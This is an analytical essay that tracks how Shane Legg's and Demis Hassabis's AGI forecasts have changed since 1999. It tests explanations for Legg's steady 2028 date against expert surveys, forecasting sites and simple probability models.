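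Legg's forecast has clearly changed twice since 1999. In 2009 his headline year moved from 2025 to 2028 because he started quoting an average instead of a most likely year. In November 2026 his 50% date moved a little more than half a year earlier. He quoted 2028 for the nearly seventeen years in between. During that time his 50% date stayed in 2028 if measured from the 2011 interview, or moved up to two years later if measured from the distribution he published on his blog.

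### Hassabis: out to the 2030s and back

Hassabis sounded more optimistic in 2023 than he did two years later. At a *Wall Street Journal* festival that spring, he said human-level AI could be "just a few years" away, as Bove (2023) reported in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* on 3 May. Bove described AGI as a machine that can understand the world at least as well as a human, and noted that experts' estimates ranged from a few years to a few decades.

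If "a few" means three to five years, the implied dates are May 2026 to May 2028. Hassabis also said "could", so he may have been giving the earliest date he thought possible rather than the one he expected.

Hassabis was more guarded in August 2024, when he argued that people often overestimated what AI could currently do and underestimated its long-term potential. By March 2025 he was predicting AGI in five to ten years, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade*, which drew on CNBC's report from DeepMind's London office. The early end of that range, 2030, matched the median date on the forecasting site Metaculus at the time.

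The table lists the statements from 2023 onwards. Words in quotation marks are those that reporters attributed to Hassabis, and the rest are paraphrases.

| Day | Words for the event | Date or window | Probability | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported 3 May 2023 | Human-level intelligence | "just a few years" | None given | May 2026–May 2028, if "a few" means three to five |
| March 2025 | "all the complicated capabilities that humans can" | Five to ten years | None given | March 2030–March 2035 |
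| December 2025 | AGI | Five to ten years | None given | December 2030–December 2035 |
| February 2026 | All the cognitive capabilities humans possess, including creativity and long-term planning | Five to eight years | None given | February 2031–February 2034 |
| May 2026 | AGI | Around 2030, possibly sooner | None given | 2030 or a little earlier |
| Earlier in 2026 than October, month uncertain | AGI | Three to five years | None given | May 2029–May 2031, if he said it in May |
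| August 2026 | AGI | "close at hand" | None given | No date |
| October 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Two to three years | None given | October 2028–October 2029 |

The window he gave at the summit in India in February 2026, which Outlook Business put in its headline, moved his forecast earlier only at the far end. That end moved from December 2035 to February 2034, while the near end stayed five years away and so moved two months later.

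In May Hassabis made a bigger change, moving his forecast to around 2030 or possibly sooner, which was earlier than his entire February window. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published in June, he also said that in ten years' time people would realise they had been standing "in the foothills of the singularity", a point at which technology starts to change too fast for anyone to predict. The remark suggests that he expected the decisive changes well before 2036, though it does not forecast AGI in any particular year.

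The "three to five years" that reporters contrasted with his October forecast is the hardest statement to date. If he said it in January or February, it would conflict with the "five to eight" he gave in India. If he said it in May, the window would run from May 2029 to May 2031, which is almost the same as "around 2030". May is more likely, so the two rows in the table may be a single forecast in different words. If he did say it in May, his October revision moved the start of the window seven months earlier and the end nineteen months earlier, a larger change than if he had given the older window in January.

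24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) converted the October forecast to 2028, or possibly 2029. It describes AGI as a level close to that of humans, while Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Both descriptions are less demanding than the definition Hassabis gave in February, which required all human cognitive capabilities. Reporters often compress definitions, so the milder wording may not be his.

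Hassabis gives no probabilities, so the only way to measure how his forecast has moved is to compare the start and end of each window with those of an earlier one. The next table does this for the four windows with a known month and for the May 2023 statement, assuming that "a few" meant three to five years.

| From | To | Near end moved | Far end moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | March 2025 | 46 months later | 82 months later |
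| March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 months later | 9 months later |
| December 2025 | February 2026 | 2 months later | 22 months earlier |
| February 2026 | October 2026 | 28 months earlier | 52 months earlier |

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Hassabis's implied dates moved at least four years later on this reading. Most of that change had happened by March 2025, as his estimate went from a few years to five to ten. The rest came from his repeating the five-to-ten-year estimate nine months later. In February 2026 his dates began to move earlier, at first only at the late end of his window, and most of the change came between then and October. The middle of his window moved more than four years earlier, from June 2033 in December 2025 to April 2029 in October 2026.

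Even so, the range he gave in October starts about two and a half years later than the one he implied in May 2023 and ends about a year and a half later. If by "a few years" he meant the earliest possible date in 2023, the two statements are not really comparable, and the October forecast is the soonest he has said he expects AGI.

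## The view that a fixed, demanding definition keeps the date steady

Legg's date barely moved for nearly seventeen years, while Hassabis's moved later and then back again, so the steadiness to be explained is mainly Legg's. The most charitable explanation is that he settled early on a demanding definition of AGI, so impressive releases that fell short of it gave him no reason to change his forecast.

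### Why a high bar might hold a date still

Some researchers who define AGI less demandingly than Legg already think it has arrived. In early October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them said such a system already existed. A system can do "a wide range" of tasks and still be bad at a few things, which Legg's definition doesn't allow, so in September 2026 he could still call any announcement of AGI premature.

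A demanding definition explains why Legg hasn't announced AGI, but not why he hasn't moved his date. Faster progress can be a reason to expect AGI sooner, even when today's systems fall well short of it.

A better argument for this view is that AGI may still need breakthroughs. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and a rising score shows that a system is getting better at that kind of task. If AGI also needs an idea that nobody has had yet, such as a way for models to keep learning after release, a higher score is little help in predicting when someone will have it. Hassabis has made this point about several capabilities, and 52.4% of the Cybernews respondents also thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

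However, many researchers who think AGI needs a breakthrough also expect it soon. Of the 103 respondents, 68 said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 54 said that it needed a breakthrough. At least 19 must have said both, since 68 + 54 is 19 more than 103. The sample is small, but it shows that people can think a breakthrough is missing without expecting AGI to come late.

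### Distance and rate

A simple model shows what a high bar does to a forecast. Suppose AI has to cover a distance D to reach the bar and progresses at a rate r. Then:

years left = D ÷ r

If a low bar for AGI is 5 units of progress away and a high bar is 10, AI advancing at 1 unit a year reaches them in 5 and 10 years. If progress speeds up by 25%, the waits become 4 and 8 years. The date for the high bar moves by two years and the date for the low bar by one, so the more demanding definition produces the less steady forecast.

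Both waits shrink by 20% because the faster rate applies to every unit still to cover. If a new model instead covers one unit at once and progress then continues at the old rate, the waits become 4 and 9 years. Both dates move one year earlier. That year is a smaller share of the longer wait, but the higher bar still doesn't keep the date any steadier in calendar years.

Forecasters do reason this way. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared its numerical predictions with events and found progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They calculated that if this pace continued, the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they revised the pace to about 75%.

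The start of the transition, January 2027, was 21 months away when the scenario appeared, and its end, at the close of that year, was 33 months away. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these become 32 and 51 months, and at 75% they become 28 and 44. The revision therefore moves the start about four months earlier and the end about seven. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't simply adopt such dates, because they expected growth in computing and staff to slow, but the more distant event again moves more.

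### Adding a missing breakthrough

Now suppose that the high bar also requires a breakthrough, which will come in nine years whatever happens to benchmark scores. AGI arrives when both conditions hold, so the wait is the longer of the two:

years left = the larger of D ÷ r and 9

At 1 unit a year, the wait is still 10 years. At 1.25 units a year, measurable progress would take 8 years, but the breakthrough takes 9, so the date moves by one year instead of two. At 2 units a year, measurable progress takes 5 years, but the date doesn't move any further. Once the rate passes 10 ÷ 9, or about 1.11 units a year, further increases don't change the date, and this is the situation in which a demanding definition does keep it steady.

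It depends, though, on the forecaster being sure that AGI needs the breakthrough. Hassabis put the chance at 50/50 in the spring of 2026. To see what such doubt does, suppose that the breakthrough has the same chance of arriving in each year and an even chance of arriving within nine. Let p be the probability that AGI needs it. Once measurable progress has reached the bar, the chance that AGI has arrived by year t is:

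(1 − p) + p × (chance of the breakthrough by year t)

If p is 50%, the first term alone is 50%, so the forecaster's 50% date is the date when measurable progress reaches the bar. That date moves with the benchmarks as much as it would if no breakthrough were in question. The table gives the years to the 50% date for the high bar.

| Chance that AGI needs the breakthrough | At 1 unit a year | At 1.25 units a year | At 2 units a year |
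|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 75% | 10 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 100% | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Even a forecaster who is 75% sure that AGI needs a breakthrough should move the date by almost five years when progress doubles. The date should stay fixed only if the forecaster is nearly certain that a breakthrough is needed. Neither founder has been that certain, since Legg sees no fundamental blockers and Hassabis said in January 2026 that existing ideas might be enough.

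The model also assumes that better AI doesn't bring the breakthrough any closer. That assumption looked weaker by November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) discussed an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR thought that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If AI doubled the speed at which researchers find new ideas, a breakthrough that would have taken nine years would take four and a half. Evidence that AI is speeding up research would then change the forecast even of someone certain that AGI needs a breakthrough.

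### Surveys that kept their wording

The model can be compared with forecasts that use a fixed definition. The research project AI Impacts has run the longest series of these, asking AI researchers about the same two events in four surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines both events. High-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour is the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions are about what is feasible, not what businesses have adopted.

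The table gives each survey's 50% date. The early respondent numbers come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the latest results from the Hungarian outlet Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
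| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

From 2016 to 2022, the date for machine intelligence looks steady, like Legg's. It moved by only one year, although AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, both appeared in that time. AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* initially put the 2022 date at 2059, and Portfolio uses that figure, but the difference is too small to matter. The wait until machine intelligence shortened by about eight years, mostly because time had passed. But the date for full automation, which respondents treated as much harder, moved 28 years further into the future.

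The steadiness ended in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The date for machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation 48 years earlier. Both dates moved earlier again in 2024, by 5 and 18 years respectively. The date for full automation, the harder target, moved more every time.

The two forecast waits shortened by nearly the same proportion. Measured from 2023, the wait for machine intelligence fell from 37 years to 24, a reduction of 35%, and the wait for full automation fell from 141 years to 93, a reduction of 34%. In 2024 the reductions were 22% and 20%. The distance-and-rate model predicts such similar reductions when people decide that progress is faster than they had thought. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents answered as if AI had begun to progress about one and a half times as fast.

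A 35% reduction fits the easier targets less well. Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or coding a payment site, and 32 of these questions were the same in 2022 and 2023. On average the predicted dates moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. A 35% reduction would have moved them by more than a year unless the average task was less than three years away. Forecasts for the demanding targets, which were distant and general, thus moved earlier by much more than forecasts for the specific tasks along the way.

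It's less clear that full automation is the more demanding of the two. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every, or nearly every, occupation. Yet respondents have always put full automation more than fifty years later. Grace and colleagues don't know why. They point out that respondents considered several particular jobs before answering about full automation, and that only the question about machine intelligence told them to assume no major disruption to science. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, say full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey told respondents to ignore adoption, so its definitions don't differ in this way, though some respondents may have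 considered it anyway.

The forecast also depends on how the survey asks for a date. In 2023 some respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machine intelligence, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others gave the probability that it would exist by certain years, and their answers put it 34 years away. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year movement between surveys. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. The movement is still probably real, since Grace and colleagues combined both kinds of question in the same way each time and found a statistically significant change among people who had answered the same version.

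The surveyed researchers' dates did not stay steady, even though the surveys kept the same wording and set a very high bar. Someone who credits the definition for Legg's steadiness could reply that each survey asked a new sample of people, while Legg is one person who has thought about his definition for decades. The samples are also imperfect. In 2024 AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. But the change in 2023 was too large for these sampling problems to explain, and Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the newly included conferences held similar opinions to the rest.

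### Forecasting sites and expert panels

The site Metaculus asks the public to forecast "weak" and "strong" versions of AGI, using criteria set in advance for each. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts of this kind went from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, even where the criteria included robotics. They give one pair of figures for both questions, so we can't tell whether forecasts for the harder version moved less. Even if they did, forecasts for a strict target with published criteria still moved much closer, despite the robotics requirement.

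The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, is less useful for this comparison because some of its questions have no fixed threshold. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert predicted 23% of the panel would say a scenario of rapid AI progress best matched the state of AI in 2030. This is a forecast of the panel's opinions, not the probability that the experts gave the scenario. Answers could change because panellists expected different progress or because they expected one another to read the scenario differently.

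The panel has also forecast progress on a fixed measure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best system would score 14% on a set of difficult programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems. The median forecast for this narrow, well-defined target was about five years too late. Anyone whose date for AGI depended on such progress had good reason to move it.

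The most demanding recent example is the forecast of a "Superhuman AI Researcher" by Lifland and colleagues. They use the term for roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. On 10 November all of them thought it would probably happen during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

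Kokotajlo's 50% date moved from nearly 26 months after November to less than 14, cutting the wait almost in half. That is close to what the distance-and-rate model gives when the rate doubles, and METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled. Although the definition was demanding, the forecast changed greatly within three months because the forecasters had learned something about the rate.

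### Legg's forecast of computing power

Legg may instead have kept his date because he had assumed fast progress from the start. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he graphed the speed of the world's fastest computers over the previous 50 years, using LINPACK, which tests machines on solving a large system of equations. He extended the graph with two supercomputers already under construction and, more tentatively, a machine that IBM hoped to build by 2019. People had told him in 1990 and again in 2000 that such growth couldn't last another decade. He expected it to continue, so his figures were 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second by 2020 and, even with some slowing after that, 10<sup>20</sup> before 2030.

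Legg's prediction for 2020 was nearly right. At the end of that year the fastest machine on the Top500 list, which ranks supercomputers by the same test, was Japan's Fugaku, at about 4.4 × 10<sup>17</sup>, a little under half of what he had predicted. The American machine Frontier passed 10<sup>18</sup> in 2022, about two years late. The prediction for 2030 looks much worse. The fastest machine at the end of 2025 reached about 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so supercomputers would need to become some 55 times faster in four years to meet it.

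LINPACK uses very precise arithmetic, however, and AI doesn't need it. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI, can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> lower-precision operations a second. A data centre with 100,000 of them, like the one Elon Musk's company xAI built in 2024, has a peak of about 10<sup>20</sup>. That peak is theoretical, not measured, so the comparison favours Legg. But in the kind of computing that matters for AI, the growth he expected came early.

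A forecaster who expects rapid growth has less to revise when it comes. Suppose two people agree that AGI, as they define it, is 10 units of progress away. Progress in the first year is 1 unit, and the rate then rises by 25% every year. One person assumes the current rate will continue and updates the forecast each year, while the other expects the acceleration from the start. The table gives the arrival date each would forecast, in years from the beginning.

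| Years elapsed | Units left | Current rate | Forecast assuming the current rate continues | Forecast assuming 25% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 1.25 | 8.2 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 1.56 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 1.95 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 2.44 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

Both people set the same bar for AGI and see the same progress, but the one who expected acceleration never moves the date, while the other moves it by more than four years. Legg's record resembles the steady column, and the AI Impacts surveys, with dates of 2060, 2047 and 2042, resemble the falling one. Legg and the survey respondents were forecasting different events, so the surveys can't show that his date was right. They do suggest that most researchers were surprised by progress he had largely expected.

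Recent scoring of forecasts supports the same conclusion. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and they were off only slightly. The people who expected the fastest progress therefore had the least to correct. But the period was short and AI progressed quickly during it, and the same people would have looked worst in a slump.

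This explanation doesn't account for everything Legg did. His "proto-AGI" came more than two years late, if DeepMind's Gato counts as one, and the 10<sup>18</sup> supercomputer came about two years late. If he had applied those delays to AGI, his 2028 date would have moved to about 2030 or 2031. He could answer that he never thought computing power was the main obstacle, and that his distribution was wide enough to allow for a delay of two or three years. But a forecaster who moved the date whenever progress differed from his expectations would probably have moved it before 2023.

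Todd's results raise a similar difficulty from the other direction, because AI progressed faster than he had projected in March 2025, when he extended existing trends to the end of 2026. Even someone who assumed continued growth would have underestimated progress, so Legg also had reason to move his date earlier. He did so only in November 2026, a month of striking scientific results. If those results persuaded him, his date responded to the speed of progress as other people's did, although he had less far to move it.

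## The view that the steadiness is mostly apparent

A forecaster's number can stay the same while the view behind it changes. The forecaster may go years without recalculating the odds, or may start using "AGI" to mean something easier to achieve. Readers may also mistake an average for a 50% date, or a rolling window for a fixed date. Each of these has affected what at least one of the two founders seems to have said.

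### Passing time

The chance that something will happen by a fixed year should fall as that year approaches, unless new evidence suggests the event is close. In December 2025 Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, the same as in 2011, although fourteen of the seventeen years had passed. Someone who had learned only that AGI hadn't arrived would have given a much lower figure.

The size of the fall depends on how Legg spread his probability over the years. In the 2011 interview he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. If he meant the end of each year, these dates are 7, 17 and 39 years after the end of 2011. The log-normal curve he used on his blog fits them well. The median wait on such a curve is the square root of the product of the 10% and 90% waits, and √(7 × 39) is about 16.5 years, close to his 17.

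The spread of the curve, σ, is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait. The 10% and 90% points of a bell curve lie 1.28 standard deviations either side of the middle, so:

σ = (ln 39 − ln 7) ÷ (2 × 1.28) ≈ 0.67

The end of 2025 is 14 years into the wait. Its distance below the middle of the curve is:

(ln 17 − ln 14) ÷ 0.67 ≈ 0.29 standard deviations

About 38.6% of a bell curve lies below that point, so Legg's answers implied a 38.6% chance of AGI by the end of 2025. It didn't arrive, so that part of the forecast drops out and the other 61.4% becomes the whole. The chance of AGI by the end of 2028 is then:

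(50 − 38.6) ÷ 61.4 ≈ 19%

The 50% date also moves, to late 2035. Half of the remaining 61.4% is 30.7%, and the original curve reaches 38.6% + 30.7% = 69.3% after about 23.8 years.

These figures rest on a few assumptions. If Legg meant the beginning of each year, the chance by 2028 is 13%, and the 50% date is still around the end of 2035. Using straight lines instead of a curve between his three answers again gives 19%, but moves the 50% date to 2039. So the chance by 2028 is fairly robust, but the new 50% date depends a good deal on the shape of the late tail.

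Legg's 2009 forecast was narrower and has aged better. *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* gives a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, which are 18 and 15 years after the end of 2009. On a log-normal curve the ratio of mean to mode fixes the spread:

σ = √(ln(18 ÷ 15) ÷ 1.5) ≈ 0.35

This curve gives a 43.5% chance of AGI by the end of 2025 and 62.9% by the end of 2028. Conditioning as before:

(62.9 − 43.5) ÷ (100 − 43.5) = 19.4 ÷ 56.5 ≈ 34%

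The chance is 24% if "by 2028" means before the start of 2028. The 50% date moves from the end of 2026 to the autumn of 2030.

The table repeats the calculation for three occasions when Legg gave a probability. The last two columns show the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 if each forecast is adjusted only for the passage of time.

| Occasion | What Legg said | 2009 forecast after ageing | 2011 interview answers after ageing |
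|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 50% | 49% | 29% |
| December 2025 | 50% | 34% | 19% |
| Late November 2026 | 65% | 26% | 13% |

In October 2023 Legg could have got his 50% from the 2009 forecast without changing his mind about anything. That was no longer possible by December 2025, so he must have come to think that AGI was closer than his old forecasts implied.

Converting the forecasts to odds shows how much they changed. A 19% chance means odds of about 0.23 to 1, and a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1. To move from 19% to 50%, Legg needed evidence about 4.4 times as likely to appear if AGI was coming by the end of 2028 as if it wasn't. Starting from the 2009 forecast, he needed evidence only 1.9 times as likely. For the 65% that Inc. Russia reported, the figures rise to 11.9 and 5.3, assuming that he was still talking about minimal AGI. Measured from the 2009 forecast, his view changed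 more in the eleven months to November 2026 than in the previous sixteen years.

It is quite plausible that Legg saw evidence that strong, and it needn't have surprised him. His 2009 forecast included some futures in which AGI came early and others in which progress was slow and AGI came in the late 2030s. If progress stayed near the middle of his expectations, he could rule out many of the early and slow futures and shift their probability toward 2028. He could therefore honestly repeat the same date, which fits the view that he had expected rapid growth from the start.

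It looks more likely that Legg's view did change, and that the change was hidden because he kept giving the same number, than that he simply repeated a number he was known for. A sceptic could point out that the 2009 blog post he cited to Fry in December 2025 doesn't contain the 50% he was repeating. But he also guessed in that interview that minimal AGI was about two years away. That guess seems to have come from considering what current systems still couldn't do, and it is consistent with 50% by 2028 without relying on the blog post.

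### The mean, the median and the late tail

Legg gave 2028 as the mean of his AGI forecast in his 2009 post, but as the date with a 50% chance of AGI in his 2023 interview with Patel. The 2009 curve put the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at 63%, so the original forecast was rather more confident than "50% by 2028" suggests. After fourteen years without AGI, the chance implied by that curve had fallen to almost exactly 50%, which is why the two versions seemed to agree. A listener who knew only the 2028 headline could not have noticed that the meaning of the date had changed or that the match was a coincidence.

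The spread of Legg's forecast changed more than its central year. He wrote in 2009 that his 90% range was perhaps more useful than his average. The upper end was 2036 in that forecast and 2050 in his 2011 interview, though the two figures aren't strictly the same kind of number. A 90% range leaves 10% outside it on the two sides combined, so the 2009 forecast gave at most a 10% chance that AGI would come after 2036. The curve fitted to his interview answers gives a 28% chance.

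Because of that longer tail, whether his forecast moved depends on which average the reader compares. The interview answers imply a mean in 2033, a median at the end of 2028 and a mode late in 2022. Compared with his 2009 forecast, the mean is about five years later, the median about two years later and the mode about two years earlier.

Legg probably hadn't changed his mind that much. His December 2011 blog forecast matched the one from 2009. The interviewer had asked him for three separate years, while on his blog he described a whole distribution, and people often give different forecasts when asked in a different way. But if he was that unsure about the late tail of his forecast, the fixed year of 2028 conveyed much more precision than he had.

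By December 2025 Legg's range for minimal AGI had narrowed to one to five years away. He didn't say how much probability he placed on that range, but if it was close to 90%, the span had shrunk from eighteen years in 2009 to four. This is arguably the biggest change in his forecast, and the headline year doesn't reflect it.

### Rolling windows

People have suspected for decades that AI researchers always predict human-level AI to be the same number of years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on 257 predictions going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of the 95 to one year. If someone gave a range, they used the midpoint, rounded down, and if someone gave a year with a 50% probability, they used that year.

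They then counted the years between each prediction and the date predicted. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years away. Of the 33 they classed as non-expert, 13 (39%) did. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without AI showed a similar pattern, although that is a very small group.

One explanation is that predicting AI in about twenty years helps a researcher's career. The researcher gets credit for working on something that will matter, and is unlikely to have to answer for the prediction before retiring. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the rival idea that experts predict AI will arrive around the time they expect to die, because they hope it will save them. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which is evidence against that idea.

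Part of the analysis was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded the basis for each prediction, such as "expert authority", a causal model or a philosophical argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts could count as an expert.

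The "non-expert" group included Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who have both spent their careers on AI. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Grace considered the expert comparison unreliable and said the two men agreed that it was based on a mistake.

The clustering survived, though it was weaker. Armstrong sorted the predictions again into four groups, and Grace published the results:

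| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The 36% is about the same share as in the original analysis, but it covers predictions 10 to 25 years away instead of 16 to 25, so the predictions are less tightly bunched. People who worked specifically on AGI, as Legg did, were also twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date in the wider range.

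Legg's early forecasts were typical of this group. His date was 26 years away in 1999, his mean was about 18 years away in 2009, and his 50% date was 17 years away in 2011. If he always put AGI 17 years away, he would have said 2042 in 2025. He said 2028, so a rolling window doesn't explain his steadiness. Armstrong and Sotala were also describing a whole field, in which most people made one or two predictions each. The pattern they found could appear even if every individual kept to a fixed date, as long as new people kept joining with dates about 20 years ahead.

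A rolling window explains a small part of Hassabis's record. Armstrong and Sotala's rule of taking the middle of each range turns his statements into single years. The "few years" he gave in May 2023 become 2027 if he meant three to five. In January 2025 he said AGI was probably three to five years away, which gives 2029. In March 2025 he said five to ten years, which gives 2032, as do his statements in December 2025 and February 2026. In May 2026 he said around 2030, and his October range gives 2028.

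He therefore looks steady from March 2025 to February 2026 only because the rule rounds down to whole years, which hides the nine-month slip in December.

In October 2026, Hassabis forecast AGI in two to three years, the shortest wait he has given. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*, as Tom's Guide reports. But his January 2025 forecast of three to five years meant January 2028 to January 2030, and the new range of October 2028 to October 2029 falls entirely inside it. The midpoints of the two ranges are three months apart. Measured by the calendar, most of his updating since the end of 2025 brought his forecast back to where it was in January 2025.

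His forecast moved several years later between January and March 2025 for no obvious reason, since AI had no great setback in that time. He may have been answering slightly different questions, or giving an optimistic range in one conversation and a cautious one in the next. Either way, the change suggests that his forecasts are accurate only to within a few years, and that small differences between them mean little.

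### Legg's wording since 2009

A fixed date also means less if the event has changed. Legg has described his in several ways, which differ over whose ability a system must match and how many weaknesses it may have:

| Occasion | Legg's description | Whose ability | Weaknesses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 blog post | "roughly human level AGI" | Not stated | Some, judging by "roughly" |
| 2011 interview | "human level", which he called vague | Not stated | Yes, he expected a machine to be below human level at some things |
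| 2023, on Twitter | Better than typical human performance on "virtually all" ordinary cognitive tasks | A typical person's | A few |
| October 2023 interview | What people can typically do, "possibly more" | A typical person's | None that testers can find with some effort |
| December 2025 interview | "minimal AGI" | A typical person's | None that a team can find in a month or two or more of looking |

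In 2023 Marcus accused Legg of moving the goalposts, comparing it to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. He cited a bet he had offered Elon Musk eighteen months earlier on when AGI would arrive. It used five criteria, which Marcus says the field generally thought reasonable. Ordinary untrained people could meet three of them but not the other two. Marcus argued from this that people in 2022 had assumed AGI meant more than beating ordinary humans.

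At about the same time, Marcus had proposed his own definition, an intelligence that is "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He put it to Legg and recalls no disagreement between them. He later added in *AGI versus broad shallow intelligence* that he had consulted both Goertzel and Legg before proposing it in 2022. *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* dates the definition to May 2023, but this is probably a slip, since Marcus's own complaint from later in 2023 puts the exchange a year and a half earlier.

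This is less damaging to Legg than it looks. Being consulted about a definition doesn't mean agreeing to every word of it, and the five criteria for the bet were Marcus's, not Legg's. The 2022 definition also compares a machine with "human intelligence" without saying whose, and this could mean a typical person's. Legg could therefore have accepted the definition in 2022 and still written what he did on Twitter a year later. The two statements do conflict over reliability if Marcus meant that a machine should be more dependable than people.

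Legg's 2011 interview provides a better answer. Asked how fast a human-level machine might improve itself, Legg replied that "human level" was "a rather vague term". He had no doubt that a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. Such a machine would fail his present test, which allows no gaps. Legg has therefore become stricter about weaknesses since 2011, the opposite of what Marcus alleged.

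The signs of progress he was looking for in 2011 were also fairly ordinary. Asked what milestone would mean that human-level AI was within five years, he suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw sights and sounds and transfer what it understood from one game to another. The "proto-AGI" he predicted that December needed only basic skills. Both were steps towards broad competence. If he had meant an artificial Einstein, he would probably have listed at least one milestone in science or art.

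This defence has a drawback. In the December 2025 interview, according to Google DeepMind's transcript, Legg said that he had first proposed "artificial general intelligence" as the name of a field of study. Other people soon began asking when AGI would arrive, so the term came to mean a kind of machine and needed a definition. He thought that perhaps he had been wrong not to supply one. If he had no settled definition in the early years, he can't have moved it, but a fixed definition can't have kept his date steady from 2009 to 2023 either.

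### What the change of wording would do to the date

How much the wording matters depends on what Legg meant by "roughly human level" in 2009. If he meant roughly what he now calls minimal AGI, he has been forecasting much the same event, and the analysis of passing time applies unchanged. In that case he has become more confident, with his odds rising by a factor of about two to four, and his date hasn't moved later.

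If Legg's earlier forecasts were for what he now calls full AGI, his date has slipped. Given the gap The Decoder reports, his 2028 forecast for that target would have moved three to six years later, to between 2031 and 2034, even though his headline date stayed the same. He would also have learned surprisingly little since then, apart from the fact that AGI had not yet arrived. Updated only for AGI not having arrived by the end of 2025, his 2009 forecast gives a 50% date of autumn 2030, and his 2011 answers give late 2035. His current dates for full AGI fall between the two.

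On a looser reading of "roughly human level", Legg's forecast date has moved earlier. If the phrase allowed a machine to be worse than people at some things, as he said in 2011, that level is easier to reach than minimal AGI and should come sooner. Existing systems may even be close to it. When Fry asked in December 2025 whether current systems showed sparks of AGI, Legg said it was "a lot more than sparks". His original date was 2025, although he hasn't claimed that AGI arrived then.

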